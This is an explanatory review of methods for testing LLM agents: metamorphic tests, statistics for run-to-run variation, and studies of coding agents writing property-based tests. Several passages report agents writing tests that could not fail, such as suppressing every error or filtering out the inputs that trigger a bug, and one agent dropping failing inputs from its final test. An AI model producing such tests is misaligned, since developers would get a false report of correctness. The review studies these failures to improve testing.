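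Exact comparison works well for times and event numbers, but less well for text such as event titles, since one run might write "Dentist" and another "Dentist appointment". Greenstein and colleagues use a language model to decide whether two function calls are equivalent, and instruct it to treat "NYC" and "New York" as the same value. A calendar test could compare dates, times and guests exactly, and use a looser comparison only for titles and notes. This matters because arguments vary more than the choice of action. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), six models repeated 19 tool-calling tasks. Consistency averaged 0.87 for which tools they called and in what order, but only 0.69 for the arguments.

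Exact comparison cannot fix bad transformations, which were the most common cause of false alarms. But transformations are easier to check when the set of actions is known. The audit in *AgentRobustBench* checks whether a rewording would change the correct tool call. For a calendar, a reviewer can check whether the new sentence still calls for the same event at the same time, which is easier than judging whether two sentences mean exactly the same thing.

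The effect on missed faults is harder to predict. With only three possible labels, two unrelated mistakes will often produce the same answer by chance. A calendar has thousands of possible dates and times, so unrelated mistakes would rarely match, and comparing actions might catch more of them. But even an exact comparison cannot reveal a mistake that both runs share.

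## How can these tests work when the same request gets different answers?

An equivalence test compares one run of a request with one run of its paraphrase. One run of each is enough for an assistant built on fixed rules. But an assistant that calls a language model may act differently from run to run, so the test can fail even if the paraphrase makes no difference.

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 the assistant receives "Book lunch with Ana next Saturday" in one run and "Next Saturday, book lunch with Ana" in another. With either wording, it books 12 December in 90% of runs and 19 December in the other 10%. The test fails whenever the two runs book different dates. Word order doesn't cause these failures, but the inconsistency may still deserve a fix, such as asking the user which Saturday they mean.

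### How often identical requests disagree

If a request leads to action *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, two independent runs both produce action *i* with probability *p*ᵢ². Adding these up over all actions gives the chance that the runs agree, so the chance that they disagree is

1 − Σ*p*ᵢ².

For the lunch, this is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. In a suite of 1,000 such tests, about 180 would report a violation even if the assistant handled word order perfectly.

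This baseline depends on the comparator. If the assistant answers "Thursday afternoon" with 2pm half the time and 2:30 the other half, two runs will disagree 50% of the time under an exact comparison, but never under a comparator that accepts any time that afternoon.

The most relevant measurements come from *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, which ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. One task was to schedule a half-hour design review with Bob at 2pm on 2 March. The ten tools, including a calendar and an email service, were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, was 1.0, the default for most providers.

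The study scored how similar the runs were, with 1 meaning identical:

| Tasks | Choice and order of tools | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling (4 tasks) | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" (4 tasks) | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| All 19 tasks | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, which is another reason to compare calendars instead of text.

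Models that chose tools consistently on a task also tended to get it right (90.2% of runs, against 61.2% for the less consistent half). Consistency of arguments barely correlated with correctness, and the study concludes that variation in arguments is harmless. That is plausible for search phrases and the text of emails, but not for the start time of a meeting. The models tested, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also old by now.

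A lower temperature reduces the baseline. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) sent each of 150 function-calling requests to three models ten times at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word. Depending on the model, only one to four requests got a correct call in some runs and an incorrect one in others. Some randomness remains because, as *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes, results can vary with how the server groups requests into batches.

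Chen, Qian and colleagues also made four harmless changes to each request, such as adding a general instruction to use the tools. They report that these changes caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as repetition did. But that ratio compares the spread of average scores over 150 requests with the spread of single outcomes, and averages naturally vary much less. Their published figures also allow a like-for-like comparison of how often two runs differ in being right or wrong:

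| Model | Same wording twice | Two different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.5% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the wording caused no more disagreement than simply asking again.

### Comparing two sets of runs

The remedy is to repeat both requests:

1. Run the original request many times, each time on a fresh copy of the calendar, and count how often each result occurs.
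2. Do the same with the paraphrase.
3. Compare the two sets of counts.

Suppose 50 runs of each wording give these results:

| Request | 12 December | 19 December |
|---|---|---|
| "Book lunch with Ana next Saturday" | 45 | 5 |
| "Next Saturday, book lunch with Ana" | 35 | 15 |

A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the gap. The tester pools the 100 results, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 50 and records the difference between the groups, then repeats this thousands of times. Only about 2% of shuffles would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Such a gap would be unlikely if wording made no difference, so word order probably matters.

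The literature review *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) describes "statistical metamorphic testing" of programs with random behaviour, including a health care simulation. The method predates language models, but Zheng and colleagues found that metamorphic studies of these models often rely on a single run or a few samples.

Free-text replies rarely repeat exactly, so counting how often each one occurs does not work. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) instead score how similar the replies to the original request are to each other and to the replies to the changed request. They then use a permutation test to check whether the two sets of scores differ by more than chance would explain.

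To show that a particular phrase changed the answer, a tester needs more than repeats of the original request as a control, because any rewording might have had the same effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first result does not by itself show gender bias. To show that "half three" causes trouble, a tester should compare it with another harmless rewording of similar size.

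### How many runs the comparison needs

Suppose the baseline is 18% and the tester wants to notice if a paraphrase raises disagreement to 25%. The standard formula for comparing two rates *a* and *b* is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With *a* = 0.18 and *b* = 0.25, *n* is roughly 540 pairs in each group. Each pair in one group consists of two runs of the original request, and each pair in the other consists of one run of the original and one of the paraphrase. The whole test therefore takes about 2,160 runs.

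Counting the actions directly takes far fewer runs. If the original wording gives 12 December in 90% of runs, a disagreement rate of 25% means the paraphrase gives it in about 81%. By the same formula, telling these two rates apart takes about 250 runs of each wording, or 500 in total.

Severe faults take far fewer runs to detect. If the assistant handles "3:30pm" correctly in all five runs and "half three" in none of five, fewer than 1% of shuffles would separate the results so cleanly. A tester can therefore start with five runs of each wording and add more only where the result is unclear, but these repeated checks require a stricter threshold. So does testing many paraphrases, because 100 harmless ones tested at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms.

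### When a consistent wording hides a difference

Counting actions also catches changes that raw disagreement rates can miss. Suppose the original request gives 12 December half the time and 19 December the other half, so two runs of it disagree 50% of the time. If the paraphrase always gives 19 December, a run of the original and a run of the paraphrase also disagree 50% of the time. The disagreement rate is the same even though the paraphrase has eliminated the 12 December answer.

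| Chance of 12 December: original | Chance of 12 December: paraphrase | Original against itself | Paraphrase against itself | Original against paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 90% | 100% | 18% | 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In the second row, the paraphrase even brings disagreement below the baseline, because it makes the assistant more consistent.

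The correct baseline is the average of the two wordings' disagreement with themselves. If the paraphrase leads to action *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, the excess over that average is

½ Σ(*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)²,

which is zero only when both wordings produce every action equally often. In the last two rows it is 25 percentage points. The procedure of Rauba and colleagues measures variation only among replies to the original request, so with an exact comparator it could miss both of these cases.

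### Repeating only the tests that failed

It takes less computation to rerun each failed test and keep the violations that recur. Cho and colleagues did this with 99,099 failed tests from their experiment on three language models, repeating each test nine times with the same follow-up input. Over ten runs, counting the original, 62% of the tests failed at least six times and 28% failed every time.

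They conclude that randomness did not cause the violations. Their result only partly supports this, because they did not also repeat pairs of identical requests as a control. If a request leads to three actions equally often, two identical requests will lead to different actions in two-thirds of runs, so even an identical pair would usually fail in most of its ten runs.

Recurrence also did little to separate real faults from false alarms:

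| Type of violation | Share that failed in all ten runs |
|---|---|
| Real faults | 21% |
| All false alarms | 23% |
| False alarms from a bad transformation | 46% |
| False alarms from the comparison of outputs | 0–11% |

A transformation that garbles the question garbles it every time, so the false alarm tends to recur across runs. A false alarm caused by a comparator error often disappears when the model words its answer differently.

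At these rates, if a developer kept only the violations that recurred in all ten runs, the 112 real faults and 68 false alarms in the earlier example would fall to about 24 and 16. The developer would lose nearly four-fifths of the real faults, and the share of violations that were real faults would barely change, from 62% to 60%.

Repeating a test still helps developers decide which violations to investigate first, because frequent failures are easy to reproduce. But repetition cannot correct a bad paraphrase or reveal a mistake the software makes with both wordings.

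### Verdicts that allow for uncertainty

Developers also need to know whether a change to an assistant's prompt or model has made it less reliable. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a tool that runs an agent repeatedly and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above a required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive.

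Suppose the agent must succeed in at least 85% of its runs and succeeds in 90%. After 50 runs, the interval is about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive, and it is still inconclusive after 100. After 200 runs, the lower end rises just above 85%, and the agent passes.

To reduce the cost, AgentAssay can check the evidence after every run and stop once it is strong enough. In experiments with four models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks, this took an average of 22 runs instead of a fixed 100, and the average cost per check fell from $0.287 to $0.064. However, every agent passed every run, and that is when a pass takes the fewest runs to establish. By Bhardwaj's formulas, a test designed to distinguish a 90% pass rate from an 80% one would take about 54 runs on average for an agent whose true rate is 90%.

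AgentAssay can also compare "fingerprints" of the runs, which summarise features such as the tools used, the number of steps and the length of the output. Bhardwaj reports that this detected changes with 86% power, whereas pass rates detected none. But the experiments did not introduce any known faults, so the 86% does not show how often the method would catch a real one, and some of the detections could be false alarms.

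The largest reported saving, 100%, comes from analysing recorded runs instead of making new ones. Recordings of the old version can serve as a baseline, but a developer who changes the assistant must still run the new version. A metamorphic test also needs a pair of related requests, and users' logs will seldom contain such a pair for the same calendar and date.

### Conditions that must never fail

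A required pass rate suits conditions that an acceptable assistant may sometimes break, but not a condition such as "never delete an event that nobody named". An assistant that deletes the wrong event in 1% of requests would still meet a required pass rate of 95%.

| Condition | What to do after one violation |
|---|---|
| Two wordings lead to the same calendar | Repeat both and compare the results |
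| The assistant understands an unusual phrase for a time | Count it towards the failure rate |
| Events that the user did not name stay the same | Fail the test |
| A search changes nothing | Fail the test |

For the last two, one violation counts even if nine reruns are clean because, as Bhardwaj points out, a single recorded run that breaks a rule proves that the agent can break it. The developer should still check that the test itself is correct, for instance that the deleted event was not part of a repeating series the user had asked to cancel.

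Repetition also helps find rare violations, but a few runs are not enough. If the assistant deletes the wrong event once in 1,000 runs, ten runs have about a 1% chance of exposing the fault. By the 3/*n* formula for clean generated tests, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of exposing it.

The developer may then be unable to reproduce the violation. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends controlling, replaying or at least logging the random parts of a run, and notes that current testing frameworks offer limited support for this. For the calendar assistant, a log should include the request, the date, the original calendar and the model's response. The developer can then rerun the rest of the program on that response to see whether the model chose the wrong event or the code mishandled a correct choice.

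Randomness also makes shrinking harder. If a request fails in 10% of runs, a shrinker that tries each shorter version once will discard most of the versions that still contain the fault. It would have to run such a version 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Replaying the logged response avoids these repeated runs when the fault is in the ordinary code, but a fault in the model's interpretation requires new runs.

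## How well do coding agents write property-based tests for existing programs?

The developer of a calendar assistant will probably want a coding agent to write the property-based tests as well. Most of the evidence on how well agents do this comes from conventional software, such as Python libraries, databases and compilers.

A property-based test needs a property worth checking, a generator of valid inputs, and a check of whether the property held. A test that Naziri and colleagues obtained from an agent illustrates all three. It concerns cronie, which runs commands on a Unix system at set times. Users write the schedule in a configuration file, where each line starts with five fields for the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. A companion program, cronnext, lists the times when a job will run.

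- Property: cronnext lists exactly the times that follow from the manual's rules.
- Generator: it draws the five fields. The manual requires the first number in a range to be no larger than the second, so the generator never produces a range such as 5-2.
- Check: a 92-line Python model of the manual's rules, which the agent also wrote, calculates the expected times.

The test failed when the last field was `*/2`, which means every second day of the week, starting from Sunday. cronnext also listed midnight on Monday.

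### From a single attempt to an agent that runs its tests

In Proptest-AI, an early method, a language model writes the tests but never runs them. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues gave three models the documentation of 40 functions from ten Python libraries. They tried two procedures, and the better one was to ask the model for up to five properties first, then for a test of each.

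With GPT-4, the best of the three models, 55% of these tests ran without errors, and 42% also passed all 1,000 runs. Vikram and colleagues assumed that the libraries were correct, so they treated failing tests as faulty.

Some generators drew invalid inputs, such as time spans too long for Python to represent. Some properties were wrong. A correct function would fail one of GPT-4's tests because the test allowed for late December dates that belong to the next ISO calendar year, but not for early January dates that belong to the previous one. An ISO week belongs to the year that contains its Thursday, so Friday 1 January 2027 falls in week 53 of 2026.

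To see whether the checks were strong enough, Vikram and colleagues altered the functions' outputs to break documented properties, for instance by reversing a list of running totals. In five attempts per function, GPT-4 produced a working test that detected the change for only 20.5% of 200 properties.

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave the job to a coding agent that can run its tests and revise them. Their method, which Naziri and colleagues call Agentic-PBT, is a set of written instructions for Claude Code. The agent works in six steps:

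1. Identify the target, which may be a file, a module or a single function.
2. Read its code, its documentation and the code that calls it.
3. Propose properties that the documentation, comments or calling code claim. The agent may not add properties that it merely believes to be true.
4. Write the tests in Hypothesis. If a generator cannot cover every valid input without also drawing invalid ones, it should leave some valid ones out.
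5. Run the tests and triage the results. For each failure, the agent considers whether it is repeatable, whether the input is realistic and whether the program really claims the property. After a false alarm it revises the test. It also reviews tests that pass, in case they check nothing.
6. Report each remaining failure, with the shrunk input, a script that reproduces the problem and, if possible, a fix.

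Reviewing passing tests can reveal missed bugs. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed every error. When the agent removed the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a bug.

The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, examined 933 modules from 100 Python packages and produced 984 bug reports, at an average cost of $5.56 each. A model scored the reports, and two of the researchers reviewed 50 random reports from the top 80%. They judged 28 (56%) to be real bugs and 16 to be worth reporting to the maintainers. The rate of real bugs among all 984 reports is probably lower, because the sample excluded the lowest-scoring fifth.

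Before discussing the cases, the two reviewers agreed only moderately more often than chance (κ = 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so it is evidently hard to tell a bug from intended behaviour in someone else's library. A revised scoring rubric helped, and 18 of the 21 reports that received full marks described real bugs.

One of the real bugs was in a function that splits a dictionary into chunks. The agent tested whether joining the chunks gave back the original dictionary. The function kept returning the first chunk, and Hypothesis shrank the failing input to a dictionary with two entries.

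A report about Easter went the other way. The agent required a date function to return a Sunday, and for the year 2480 it returned a Friday. The maintainers replied that this was intended. The function had returned a date in the Julian calendar, and the agent had looked up its weekday in the modern one. (The test printed in that report also swallows its own errors, so it could never have failed. A separate script shows the Friday.)

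### Ten programs in five domains

Python libraries are a fairly easy case, because a test can call them directly with numbers or lists. Naziri and colleagues tried both methods on ten programs, six of which take database queries, configuration files, or C and C++ code as input. For these six, they spent about 30 minutes per domain preparing a small harness that runs the program and returns its output. The model still had to write the property, the generator and the check.

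The comparison covered 30 features of each program and used Claude Opus 5. Agentic-PBT wrote about a third as many tests as Proptest-AI at a similar cost. Its tests covered more of the code in seven programs, while Proptest-AI's covered 5% to 9% more in cronie and the two compilers, GCC and Clang. In a sample of 30 failures from each method, 9 of Agentic-PBT's and 4 of Proptest-AI's were real, which is too few to establish a difference. The failures came from long runs of the finished tests and had not been triaged, so Agentic-PBT's 30% is not comparable with the 56% for the agent's own reports.

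The researchers also used Agentic-PBT to look for bugs in 742 features, mostly in older versions of the same programs. A model discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each candidate before reporting it.

| Programs | Input | Reported | New and confirmed | Duplicates | Pending | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAX, PyTorch (deep learning) | Python values | 50 | 30 | 6 | 13 | 1 |
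| vLLM, SGLang (serving language models) | Python values, prompts | 66 | 8 | 36 | 21 | 1 |
| PostgreSQL, ArangoDB (databases) | Queries | 32 | 5 | 1 | 26 | 0 |
| OpenSSH, cronie (system software) | Configuration files | 18 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GCC, Clang (compilers) | C and C++ code | 14 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | 180 | 65 | 44 | 68 | 3 |

Maintainers have fixed 23 of the 65 new bugs. The duplicates are real bugs that other people had already reported, but only after the knowledge cutoff of the model that found them, so they could not have come from its training data. The number of rejections is low largely because of the filtering, so it is weak evidence of how many false alarms the agent raised.

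Of the 180 reports, 24 concerned crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. The other 156 concerned wrong results, which a test can detect only if it checks a property of the output.

The main difference from specialised fuzzers is that they would miss most of the 156 wrong results, because they look for crashes and, in SQLancer's case, also check one fixed relation between queries. In 12-hour runs on the two compilers, the fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes, while the fuzzer GrayC and Agentic-PBT found 4 each. None of Agentic-PBT's crashes matched one from either fuzzer. Agentic-PBT reached 73% to 79% as many branches of the compilers' code as MetaMut, and 85% as many in PostgreSQL as the database fuzzer SQLancer, but it was testing only 30 features of each program, while the fuzzers could explore the whole program. In PyTorch, where all the tools tested the same 50 functions, it reached 1.1 to 1.4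 times as many branches as two fuzzers. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining a fuzzer's inputs with properties that a model takes from the documentation.

A model labeled 500 of the agent's tests by where their properties came from. For 78%, the property was in the documentation, and for 14% it was in the code. The model also labeled 41% of the checks as comparing the output with another run or another implementation. For programs that serve language models, some tests sent the same prompt alone and alongside other requests, then required equal responses. The agent used these metamorphic relations because a prompt has no single correct response.

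Some documented behaviour is hard to check because the program never shows it. The cronie manual explains which lines of a configuration file are jobs and which are settings, but cronie doesn't report how it read a given line. cronie accepts at most 1,000 settings, so the agent's test wrote 1,000 of them and then added the line in question. An error meant that cronie had read the line as a setting. Without outside knowledge of this limit, the agent would have had no way to check the property.

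### How many known bugs agents find

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many bugs agents miss, which the results above don't show. It planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and divided them among 100 problems. A language model proposed each bug as a change to the library's code, and people reviewed it. Each bug had to violate a documented property, leave the library's existing tests passing and be hard to spot by reading the code. Jing and colleagues dropped or redesigned any problem in which two reference models both found every bug, so the set is deliberately difficult.

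An agent finds a bug if one of its tests fails on the faulty library and passes once the researchers remove that bug. The researchers ran each agent with two prompts. In the open-ended prompt, they asked for a test that fails on the current library. In the other, they asked for at least five Hypothesis tests covering the documentation and listed kinds of properties to look for.

| Model | Bugs found, open-ended prompt | Bugs found, property-based prompt |
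|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Opus 4.8 gained the most from the property-based prompt, because under the open-ended prompt it tended to stop after exposing one bug, even though that prompt warned that there might be more. A shorter version of the property-based prompt, without the list of properties or the target of five tests, brought it to 80.8%. Opus could already write the tests, and the prompt only had to ask for thorough ones. Grok 4.1 Fast did worse with the property-based prompt, and DeepSeek's small drop is within the margin of error.

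Agents also found fewer of the harder bugs. On average across both prompts and all models except Opus 4.8, they found 66% of the bugs that depend on at most one condition on the input, 60% of those that need several conditions at once, and 51% of those that appear only across several calls.

When agents missed a bug under the property-based prompt, the cause was usually the generator. In 31% of 160 sampled misses, the agent had excluded the inputs that trigger the bug with Hypothesis's `assume` function, which discards inputs that fail a condition. One test for a bug that affects only duplicate values began with `assume(val1 != val2)`. In another 31%, the generator drew from the wrong range. Naziri and colleagues saw an agent do something similar in PyTorch when it reported a failure and then left the inputs that cause it out of its final test.

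Newer models do somewhat better. In *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), two property-based testing agents using Claude Opus 5 found 85% and 88% of the same 365 bugs. The researchers first replaced the benchmark's documentation because some passages revealed a property or even the bug itself, so the older percentages may be slightly too high.

### Properties from requirements and properties from code

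An agent that derives properties from a program's code can only test whether the program is consistent with itself. That may be enough for a mature library with careful documentation, but an agent-built program may consistently implement the wrong rule.

Shukla and colleagues compared two testing agents on 25 web applications that Claude models had built from written requirements. The first agent wrote properties from the requirements before it read the code. The second, an adapted version of Agentic-PBT, saw only the code. A reviewing agent, also running on Claude Opus 5, examined the failing tests and counted 169 distinct bugs. Both testing agents found 70 of them, the first alone found 56, and the second alone found 43. People checked 25 of the bugs and judged all of them genuine.

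The lead of 126 to 113 isn't statistically significant, and in two further runs the agent that saw only the code found more. Across the runs, the agent with only the code found more failures on malformed input, while the agent with the requirements found more violations of the rules that users rely on. In a photo-sharing application, for instance, following a public account should take effect immediately. It didn't if the user had asked to follow the account while it was private, because the old request stayed pending after the account became public.

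The source of the property matters even when both agents find the bug. Under the requirements of one chat application, members with the right permission could remove others of equal rank. The server allowed this, but the flag that controls the remove button did not. Both agents noticed the mismatch, but the agent that had seen only the code proposed changing the server to match the flag, so both would have violated the requirements.

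In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri (2026) isolated the effect of the specification by changing one line of the prompt, so that the model writing the tests either did or did not receive the specification as a checklist of rules. Tests written with the checklist caught more real bugs and rejected less correct code. Combining eight test suites written without the checklist still gave far worse results.

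### From documented languages to ordinary requests

Much of this should carry over to the parts of a calendar assistant that work with structured data. PBT-Bench includes several libraries for dates and calendar files, and an agent that can test those can probably test whether `move_event` keeps an appointment the same length.

When the agent tested PostgreSQL, the manual defined which queries are valid and what each part means, and another database function could calculate the expected value. Nobody has written such a manual for the requests users type to an assistant, so an agent asked to test "Move the dentist to half three" has to rely on the same knowledge of English that it used to build the assistant.

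A developer can fill part of the gap by writing down the assistant's conventions: "afternoon" runs from noon to 6pm, moving an event keeps its length, and the assistant asks the user what "next Saturday" means. An agent can turn each rule into a property, as it does with a manual. But the rules have to be fairly complete. Shukla and colleagues expect their method to work less well when the specification is thin or outdated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's tests in *TestSuiteBench* caught far fewer faults when the model worked from ordinary documentation.

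Misusing `assume` could do more damage in tests of natural-language software than in tests of SQL. The agent's PostgreSQL test skipped every query that the server rejected, so it could not detect a server that wrongly rejects valid queries. The PostgreSQL manual at least defines which queries are valid, but no manual defines which requests a calendar assistant should understand. A calendar test that skips every request the assistant says it does not understand can pass even if the assistant fails to understand an ordinary phrase such as "half three". Developers who review agent-written tests should therefore check which inputs the tests discard before they check the assertions.

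## Does telling the building agent to use these methods make its software more correct?

Adding "Use property-based testing" to a request for a calendar assistant may not make the program more correct. In an experiment on instructions like this one, published by the programmer Dan Luu in September 2026, agents that received no testing instructions scored above average. Jing and colleagues studied a different task, finding planted bugs in finished libraries, and most of the agents they tested found more bugs when the prompt asked for property-based tests.

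The task was to write a Rust decoder for Zstd, a file-compression format. Luu had used the same task in an earlier experiment comparing programming languages. The agents received the format's public specification, but had no internet access and never saw the tests used to score them. They all ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Luu compared 26 prompts and four skills. Most of the prompts named a technique or a tool. Skills are files of instructions that an agent can open when it judges them relevant. Each prompt and skill had 80 runs at medium reasoning effort and 80 at very high effort. A run succeeded only if its decoder passed every hidden test.

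No condition stood far above the rest. The table shows ten of them, ranked by correctness over both effort levels.

| Rank of 30 | Instruction | What the agents mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Luu's own skill | Looked for risky areas and wrote somewhat better random tests |
| 2 | Property-based testing | Used the Rust library proptest, and sometimes found bugs |
| 6 | "Make no mistakes" | Behaved as if they had no instruction |
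| 9 | None | Wrote ordinary unit tests |
| 11 | Metamorphic testing | Checked sensible relations in parts that were rarely wrong |
| 15 | Fuzzing | Fed the decoder random bytes |
| 24 | Test-driven development | Wrote twice as many tests, many of them trivial |
| 25 | QuickCheck | Wrote simple property-based tests that checked little |
| 28 | Differential testing | Wrote the same piece of code twice and compared the results |
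| 30 | Verus, a proof tool | Proved simple facts about arithmetic, not about the decoder |

At very high effort, the property-based and fuzzing conditions did a little better on average than the formal methods, which use proofs or exhaustive checks of a mathematical model. At medium effort, the results were mixed. The type of method explains little of the rankings, since QuickCheck finished 25th and proptest 3rd, and both are property-based libraries.

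Luu warns against reading much into the ranking, and the result for the joke prompt "Make no mistakes" supports his warning. It ranked above no instruction, although he found no difference in what the agents did. If half the runs in each of two conditions succeed, 160 runs per condition are only enough to distinguish a gap of about 11 percentage points or more from chance. The gap must be even larger when someone picks the best of 30 conditions.

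A popular skill called ECC ranked 10th, just behind no instruction, but that rank is misleading. Seven of its runs never opened the skill and nine opened it late, and all 16 produced correct decoders. Among the runs that the skill influenced, the success rate was below average.

Luu also leaves out most of the experimental details. Some initially striking results came from errors in the set-up, which he then fixed. In the earlier comparison of languages, he had fixed more than 100 such errors and expected to find more. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which technique is best, but the agents' behavior during the runs is more informative.

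### What the agents did with the instructions

When Luu told agents to use a technique, they usually wrote their normal tests and added a superficial version of the technique. In 63 of 160 runs with QuickCheck, the agent checked only one property.

Many of the random tests never reached the code that was likely to be wrong. A Zstd file has a strict structure, so a decoder rejects almost any random string of bytes within the first few steps, and thousands of such inputs exercise the same few error paths. Small random changes to a valid file mostly had the same result. The agent generated random inputs with a valid structure in only 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs, and in half of those it found real bugs, some of them difficult.

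Other tests reached the risky code with data that could not expose the bug. Parts of a Zstd file store bits in an order that the decoder has to reverse, and agents often forgot to do so. Their tests used palindromes such as 1001, which are the same in both directions, so a decoder that reads in the wrong direction passes. Some blocks also contain four separate streams of data, and a small table gives their positions. Several agents tested this with four identical streams, which makes it hard to tell if the decoder mixes them up.

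The metamorphic tests had a different weakness. One relation required the output to stay the same when the tester inserted a frame that decoders must skip. Another required the same output when the compressed data had its block boundaries in different legal places. Both relations are correct, but neither covers the areas that agents got wrong most often.

Differential testing, which compares two implementations of the same thing, should have caught some of these mistakes, but no agent wrote two complete decoders. In 135 of the 160 runs the agent compared something, though it was generally trivial. Where the comparison might have exposed a bug, the agent had usually put the same bug in both versions.

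Audits had a similar problem. When Luu asked agents to audit their finished code, 151 of 160 reported an issue and changed something, but they often repeated the original mistake in the audit. In 42 runs the agent gave the audit to a separate agent. These runs did worse, perhaps only because agents asked for help when the code was already bad.

Asking for more tests of any kind seems to have little effect either. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. GPT-5.2 normally wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues. When the prompt required at least one, it wrote them for 96%. It solved 359 issues in each case, with 27 solved only under the requirement and 27 only without it. Kimi K2 Thinking normally wrote tests for nearly every issue. When the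 prompt told it not to write any, it used about half as many input tokens and solved 13 fewer issues. The drop in solved issues is not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6 percentage points.

### A short skill that describes the usual mistakes

Luu wrote his own skill in a minute or two. It contains five instructions, which amount to the following:

- Before writing code, list the areas likely to hide subtle bugs, the likely mistakes in each and other plausible readings of the specification. Choose checks for which the right and wrong readings give different results.
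- Afterwards, work out the results for the risky areas again in a fresh context, without seeing the program or reusing its functions.
- Use property-based or random tests where feasible, but spend little effort on tests that only look for crashes.
- Generate inputs that reach interesting parts of the program, even if this requires structured data.
- Settle doubtful details by independent reasoning, also in a fresh context.

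This condition scored highest, though not for all the intended reasons. More of the agents' random tests were meaningful, but the agents almost never used a fresh context. They identified risky areas well but tested them less well. In one run, the agent listed the reversed bits as a risk, derived the expected behaviour separately and audited the code, but still delivered a decoder that read the bits in the wrong order. Its test data was a palindrome, which reads the same in either order, so the test could not detect the error.

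The official skill for Hegel, another property-based testing library, is more than 20,000 tokens long, including its reference guide. Compared with just naming the library, it raised the cost of a run by 26% at medium effort and 41% at very high effort, and correctness was slightly worse. Agents given the skill wrote more tests, but these mostly checked that malformed data did not crash the decoder or that simple values survived encoding and decoding. Luu suspects that such skills fail because they read like tutorials. The model has already learned what property-based testing is, so instructions should correct its recurring mistakes instead.

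In his own projects, Luu gets better results by setting up a sensible test structure, looking at what the agent does with it, and then typing a few more sentences. With a single prompt at the start, the developer has no chance to notice a palindrome. Luu is reporting his experience rather than a measurement, and his approach requires a developer who knows what a useful test looks like.

### Why more inputs cannot reveal a shared misreading

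One step in the decoder adds a constant to a number stored in two bytes:

`byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00`

Many agents wrote `|`, a bitwise "or", in place of the last `+`. The two formulas give the same result only when the second byte is 0 or 128, so a test with random bytes should expose the error almost immediately. But if the agent also writes `|` in the formula that calculates the expected value, the test passes for all 65,536 pairs of bytes.

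The same thing can happen with any requirement. Let *m* be the probability that the code misreads it, and *s* the probability that the code and the test misread it in the same way. When only the code is wrong, suppose each generated input has a probability *d* of exposing the mistake. After *n* independent inputs, the probability that the program contains an undetected misreading is

*s* + (*m* − *s*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

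The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The first does not depend on *n* at all. With *m* = 10% and *d* = 1%, the formula gives:

| Generated inputs | *s* = 4% | *s* = 2% | *s* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 2.0% | less than 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.0% | 2.0% | effectively 0 |

These values are only illustrative, but even small ones add up over many requirements. If a program has 50 requirements and *s* is 4% for each, independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one shared misreading survives, no matter how long the tests run.

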